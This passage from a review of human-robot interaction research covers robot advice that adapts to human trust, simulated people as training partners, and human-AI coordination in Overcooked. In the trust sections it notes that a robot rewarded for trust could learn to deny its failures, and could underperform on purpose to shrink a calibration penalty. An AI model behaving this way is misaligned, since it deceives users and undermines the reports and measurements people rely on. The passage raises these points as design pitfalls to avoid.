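Participants searched 40 sites in each of three missions and had to balance a soldier's health against time. One robot learned how much each person valued the two and adopted those values in its advice. Another learned the person's values but kept its own fixed ones, and a third did not learn at all. In the experiment where the robots started without good information about people's values, 24 people gave these results:

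| Average per mission | No learning | Learned but kept own values | Adopted person's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (0–1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Sites where person followed advice (of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Performance by person's own values | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

People trusted the robot that adopted their values significantly more and found the work less demanding, but performance did not differ significantly. The researchers suggest that people usually had enough information to make their own decisions, and followed the advice more often because it matched what they wanted to do. In another experiment, 30 people used robots that started with a good estimate of typical values. Here, adopting each person's values did not increase trust, and people said they would be less willing to rely on the adaptive robot than on the one that did not learn.

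Modelling trust has improved performance in other tasks. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), 20 people supervised a robot that collected objects and could ask for assistance. The median score was 84 when the robot took their trust into account and 69 when it did not (p = 0.0007). People also interrupted it less, though this is an improvement only if the robot would have succeeded without the interruptions. Asking for help is a more honest way to get someone to step in than failing on purpose.

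### High trust and warranted trust

The trust bonus in the 2021 simulation works because the simulated person's trust can rise only when the robot's advice turns out to be right, so rewarding trust is close to rewarding accuracy. People's trust in real robots also depends on other things, and a robot that learned to maximise trust could exploit any of them. In an experiment with delivery robots, *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) found that denying a failure was the most effective way to prevent a loss of trust. A robot with a large enough trust bonus would therefore learn to deny its mistakes.

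A robot can also lose a person's trust when its advice is good. In *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) simulated a very cautious person with an equally cautious robot, and trust was generally low even though their values matched. The robot chose the recommendations that were best on average, but the person judged each one by its outcome.

Suppose the chance of a threat at each site is 30%, and the person loses 9 points if injured and 1 point for using protection. Going without protection loses 2.7 points on average, so the robot should recommend protection. But seven sites out of ten have no threat, and there the advice looks overcautious. At a single site, a trust bonus of more than 4.25 points would lead the robot to recommend going without protection, because that advice looks right more often.

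Engineers also differ in what they count as trust. The trust term in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* mainly rewards a car for being predictable, so it treats a predictably aggressive car as almost as trustworthy as a considerate one. The penalty is 0.20 when a driver is 90% sure that the car will give way, 0.28 when the driver is 90% sure that it will push in, and 0.93 when the driver can't tell which it will do.

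Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, distinguish trust, which is a person's attitude, from trustworthiness, which depends on the robot. They recommend matching trust to what the robot can do in each task rather than maximising it, since a robot that grasps objects reliably may still be bad at handing them over. They are most concerned about people who come to trust a robot too much after many routine successes, while its hardware may be wearing out. Single-session studies cannot detect this problem.

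A robot can use an estimate of trust to correct overreliance without deceiving anyone. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) describes a decision aid that changes how much information it shows based on the user's estimated trust and workload. One version shows more information when trust is very likely to be high, so that people accept fewer bad recommendations.

Engineers could put the same idea into the reward by penalising the gap between how much a person trusts the robot with each task and how often it actually succeeds. If the robot succeeds with the glass 10% of the time but the person expects 80%, the penalty would be large, whereas a trust bonus would encourage that expectation. But the robot could also reduce the gap by performing worse for someone who distrusts it. The reward would still need a term for doing the task well, and the success rate would have to come from tests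 in which failing could not increase the robot's reward.

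## Simulated people as training partners

A robot that learns by trial and error usually practises with simulated people, as the emergency-steering car did and as HMIway-env allows. What the robot learns depends on how they behave, so engineers have to decide how closely the simulated people must resemble real ones.

### Accuracy where it matters

Markkula and Dogar recommend focusing on the behaviour that most affects an interaction, and they judge the interaction's success by safety, performance and the person's satisfaction. They distinguish two ranges of human behaviour, which they call envelopes. The feasible envelope contains everything a person can do that still achieves the task acceptably, so it excludes superhuman reactions. The preferred envelope is the smaller range of behaviour the person would choose. A robot that forces someone out of the preferred envelope makes the interaction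 slower or less pleasant, and one that forces them out of the feasible envelope can make it fail completely, which on a road may mean a crash.

Suppose a car changes lanes in front of a driver who is going 8 m/s faster. The driver must brake to the car's speed before the gap closes:

| Gap | Braking needed if the driver reacts in 1 s | Braking needed if the driver reacts in 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 1.0 m/s² | 0.9 m/s² |
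| 12 m | 8.0 m/s² | 4.0 m/s² |
| 10 m | 16.0 m/s² | 5.3 m/s² |

Cars can brake at roughly 8 to 10 m/s² on a dry road. If a simulated driver reacts in half a second when real drivers need a full second, the error hardly matters at 40 metres, but at 10 metres the model predicts an unpleasant but manageable stop where a real driver would certainly crash.

To guess which details matter, Markkula and Dogar suggest asking how far one could simplify an aspect of human behaviour before an interaction between people turned out differently. They imagine driving on a motorway where driver models control all the other cars. If you are only following the car ahead, a simple model will probably do, as long as its speeds and accelerations stay within the usual human range. But a model that never reacts late or brakes too hard is safer to follow than a person, so a car that relies on it to predict real drivers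 may not drive defensively enough. Adding rare late reactions and hard stops could solve this without a detailed model of where drivers look.

Merging probably requires much more. The simulated drivers would need consistent goals, and would have to signal their intentions with indicators or lane position, respond to your signals, and make room where that is the local norm. Markkula and Dogar present this list as a hypothesis that still needs testing in experiments. They add that models learned from recordings don't remove the need for such experiments. A learned model may imitate people impressively, but engineers can't tell whether it is good enough until they know which aspects of behaviour affect the interaction.

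### Eight drivers and six givers

Engineers often judge a simulated person by how closely its behaviour matches recordings of real people. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this measure identifies the best training partners in two tasks, driving on a motorway and taking an object from someone's hand.

For the driving task, they built eight driver models. Six used recordings from German motorways, and two moved at random:

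| Driver model | How it chooses its actions | Crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gipps | Rules for a safe speed | 0% |
| Krauß | Similar rules, with a different formula | 0% |
| Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) | A formula that balances speed and distance | 0.06% |
| Simple neural network | Imitates the average recorded action | 63% |
| Mixture network | Imitates several possible actions and their probabilities | 49% |
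| Attention network | Also takes account of the last few moments | 45% |
| Random | Random acceleration forwards and sideways | 91% |
| Wider random | The same, with stronger sideways acceleration | 98% |

IDM is a standard model of how drivers follow one another:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v / v₀)⁴ − (d* / d)²]

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ the desired speed and d the gap to the car ahead. The desired gap, d*, is larger when the driver is going faster or closing in on that car. The constant a is the maximum acceleration, which Jiang and colleagues set to 0.73 m/s².

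Suppose a driver wants to drive at 33 m/s and is following a car at 25 m/s, with a desired gap of 39.5 metres. If the gap is 60 metres, the driver speeds up gently, at 0.17 m/s². If it is 30 metres, the driver slows down at 0.78 m/s². An IDM driver always applies this formula and is never distracted.

The handover task had six models of the person giving the object. Three moved the hand along a path that did not depend on the robot: a straight line, part of an ellipse, or a variation on recorded human movements. The other three were neural networks that reacted to the robot's hand. The simulation treated each hand as a point, and a handover succeeded when the two points came within 20 centimetres of each other.

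The researchers fitted each data-based model twice, using separate recordings. The robot practised with one version, and the other served as a test partner. They trained one policy with each training partner, repeated the training three times, and tested every policy with all the test partners for that task. A policy's score was its average reward across these tests.

### Choosing a partner by its realism

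To judge how well a realism measure chooses a training partner, Jiang and colleagues calculated its regret:

regret = (best score − score with the chosen partner) / (best score − worst score)

Suppose the best policy scores 24 points and the worst scores 14. If the policy trained with the partner that a measure rates most realistic scores 19.5, the measure's regret is (24 − 19.5) / (24 − 14) = 0.45. Regret ranges from 0, when the top-rated partner produces the best policy, to 1, when it produces the worst.

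The first measure in the table below compares simulated and recorded people on features such as speed and acceleration. The others first reduce each recorded movement to a few numbers that capture most of the variation.

| Realism measure | What it compares | Regret, driving | Regret, handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average feature difference | How often each speed, acceleration and so on occurs | 0.00 | 1.00 |
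| Coverage | Share of human movements with a similar simulated one | 0.00–0.20 | 1.00 |
| Fréchet distance | Averages and spread of the movements | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Density | How closely simulated movements cluster around human ones | 0.01–0.85 | 0.07 |
| Diversity gap | How varied the movements are | 0.39 | 0.07 |

No measure reliably identified the best partner in both tasks. In driving, the simple neural network scored best on average feature difference, and it was the best partner despite crashing in 63% of cases. In the handover task, the giver that varied recorded human movements scored best on the same measure. The researchers also thought it looked among the most human, yet it was the worst partner of the six.

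Density came closest to working in both tasks. But in driving, its regret jumped to 0.85 when the researchers summarised each movement with three numbers instead of two or four. An engineer could not tell which setting to trust without training and testing the policies, which the measure is supposed to make unnecessary.

These measures can also miss obvious faults. A simulated driver who behaves normally for most of a trip and then hits another car still has mostly normal speeds and distances. The comparison gives the final second the same weight as any other, although that second matters most for training a car to avoid collisions. This supports Markkula and Dogar's argument that accuracy matters more in some aspects of behaviour than in others.

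Regret measures only where a policy falls between the best and the worst, so a regret of 1 would be a trivial loss if all the policies scored nearly the same. Jiang and colleagues report that the scores in their experiments differed enough for the comparison to be meaningful.

### Why bad drivers might be good partners

A policy can score higher when it has trained with a different driver model from the one used in the test. When tested with IDM drivers, the policy trained with IDM drivers averaged 26.9 points, and policies trained with five other models (Gipps, Krauß and the three neural networks) all scored higher.

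Policies trained with the neural networks generally did well with the rule-based drivers too, but policies trained with the rule-based drivers did worse with the neural networks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the networks' mistakes gave the car difficult situations to practise on. They compare this to adversarial training, which makes a policy more robust by deliberately exposing it to hard cases.

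The random drivers crashed most often, but policies trained with them performed poorly. The researchers hypothesise that difficult behaviour helps only if it keeps enough structure to learn from. A driver who brakes late behind a slowing lorry teaches the car to leave more room in that situation, whereas random swerving gives it no clue about when to be careful.

This is plausible, but the experiment didn't vary difficulty separately from everything else. The overall scores also favour training with partners that crash, because five of the eight test drivers crashed in about 45% of cases or more, so practising with erratic drivers was partly practice for the test.

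That objection doesn't apply to the IDM result, because IDM test drivers hardly ever crash. But Gipps and Krauß drivers never crashed, and practising with them was still better than practising with IDM drivers. Their acceleration varied much more than IDM's, which might have made practice harder in a useful way. This is only a guess, because the three models also differ in other ways.

The pattern was less clear in the handover task, where the giver and the robot shared a goal. The worst giver ignored the robot's movements, but this can't fully explain its poor result. The giver that moved along part of an ellipse also ignored them, yet it was apparently almost the best partner, since the density measure favoured it and had a regret of only 0.07.

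The study didn't test any of these policies with real people. The test partners came from separate recordings but used the same kinds of model as the training partners, so they may share the same faults. The driving episodes lasted 30 seconds, and the simulated handovers left out arms, fingers and the object being handed over. The simulated people didn't change their behaviour with experience, so the study couldn't measure adaptation over time.

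Its negative result is still convincing, because a measure that can't identify the best partner in such simple tasks is unlikely to be reliable in harder ones. In the spacecraft-landing experiment, a more human-like model made it easier to infer what people wanted. A training partner has a different purpose, and the surest way to evaluate one is to test the policy trained with it.

### Learning to cook with people

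Earlier experiments did include real people, in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two players share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both get the same points, so they do best by dividing the work and keeping out of each other's way.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used the game to examine self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. Self-play had produced agents that beat experts at Go. Carroll and colleagues argued that it would work less well when the agent has to cooperate, because a partner's mistakes lower the agent's score, whereas an opponent's mistakes raise it. In their competitive example, the agent expects 3 points but gets 7 when its opponent makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, it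 expects 8 points but gets 1 when its partner makes a mistake.

The researchers recorded people playing together, with 12 to 17 usable games for each of five kitchens. They trained a human model to imitate the players in half the games, and an agent practised with this model. They trained a second model on the other half and used it as a test partner.

Agents trained by self-play did very well with copies of themselves but much worse with the test partner. The agent that had practised with the human model did much better with that partner. Sixty people then each played with an agent trained with the human model, by self-play, or in a group of other agents. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than the agents trained by self-play (p = 0.01) and in a group (p < 0.01). It scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better alternative in the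 other two.

The human model helped least in two kitchens where it imitated people poorly. An agent that planned its moves was even more sensitive to errors in the model. It improved when it had an exact model of its test partner, but with the slightly different imitation it got stuck repeating the same moves and sometimes did much worse. This suggests that a flawed model can be useful for practice but harmful for planning, although planning was practical in only two kitchens.

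The self-play agents were inflexible. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually relied on both players moving in one particular direction, and kept colliding with a person until the person gave way. People also learned to stay out of an agent's fixed route. Carroll and colleagues think this adaptation partly explains why the human model helped less with real people than in simulation, where the test partner couldn't adapt.

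The imitation also behaved more randomly than a self-play agent, so practising with it exposed the agent to more situations. This variety, rather than the imitation's resemblance to people, might explain the benefit. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, but suggested training one agent in many kitchens to see whether variety could make self-play work.

### Varied partners instead of human data

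Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, trained an agent without using recordings of people. They first trained 32 agents separately by self-play and saved three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and fully trained. The new agent then practised with all 96 versions, a method they called Fictitious Co-Play.

In an online study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents trained in different ways. They delivered more soup with the new agent than with one trained with a human model (p < 0.001), and they preferred the new agent as a partner.

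Unskilled partners were an essential part of the training. When the new agent had practised with them as well as with skilled ones, it and a simulated human made an average of 10.6 deliveries per game, compared with 4.7 when it had practised only with fully trained partners. When it played with an untrained partner, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. An agent that has practised only with experts hasn't learned what to do when its partner stands still, which the people in the study did much of the time.

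This weakens the case for imitating people, but it isn't a direct test of whether human-like behaviour helps. The agent trained with a human model had one practice partner, while the new agent had 96. The researchers also recorded only five games per kitchen and used half of that data to build the human model. Strouse and colleagues suggest that varied partners and human-like ones might work best together.

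A single imitation can also miss much of the variety in human play. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) found that imitations didn't cover the full range of ways real players divided the cooking and deliveries. Tests with simulated people are therefore incomplete, and the same may be true of the driving study. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) combines the approaches by training a model that can generate many different partners, then adjusting it with a small amount of human data so that the partners are more like people.

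*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports that practice with varied, suboptimal partners carried over to games with 40 real people.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues varied both the kitchens and the partners in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026). Jha and others had shown in 2025 that self-play across many kitchens helps agents cooperate with people, much as Carroll and colleagues had suggested it might. But in a simpler task where two players had to meet at the same place, an agent trained this way scored only about half as much as the agent from Zhang, Liang and colleagues when both the partner and the locations were unfamiliar.

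The new agent practised in computer-generated kitchens with several partners at different stages of training. It also learned to predict what the game would look like a moment later, which depends partly on what the partner does. Seventy-three people then played with it and five other agents in two kitchens it had not trained in. It scored highest, although four of the others had trained in those kitchens. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others.

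The changing kitchens and the prediction task probably contributed to the method's advantage, and removing the prediction task clearly reduced the agent's performance with other agents. More varied partners were not the reason, since by the researchers' measure the method's partners behaved more alike, on average across the five standard kitchens, than those of two competing methods.

This training used no human recordings, but the agent still developed something like a model of human behaviour. It could predict people's next movements better than chance, and its internal estimate of a partner's skill loosely matched how much experience people said they had. Zhang and colleagues didn't include an agent trained on human data in their comparison with real people, so such data might have improved the result.

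### Partners that learn from the robot

People in these experiments played only briefly with each agent. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) measured performance over repeated rounds of Overcooked. Pairs of people improved as they worked out a shared strategy, while human-AI pairs performed at about the same level throughout. As in the lane-keeping example at the beginning, the joint score did not show how the person and the agent divided the work. That division still varied, and people seemed to prefer delivering dishes to filling pots.

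The Overcooked human model was static, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained with it can't learn to make use of people's ability to adapt. This limitation is more serious for driver assistance. Whether a car prevents overreliance depends on how drivers change as they come to trust it, so by Markkula and Dogar's argument, the training partner needs to represent that change accurately.

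Suppose a car can warn the driver before handing back control, but loses 2 points for each warning because warnings are annoying. With a warning, the driver always takes over in time. Without one, the simulated driver notices the handover 90% of the time, and the car loses 10 points whenever the driver misses it. The car loses 1 point on average by staying silent, so it learns not to warn. If a real driver notices only 60% of unannounced handovers after a month of uneventful driving, the car loses 4 points on average by staying silent and should have warned the driver.

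More practice with the same simulated driver would not correct this. The driver's attention would have to decline as the car kept performing well, and training would have to last long enough to include the consequences. Engineers would also need recordings of real drivers over months to know how quickly attention declines. A simulated driver who became inattentive too soon would teach the car to give unnecessary warnings.
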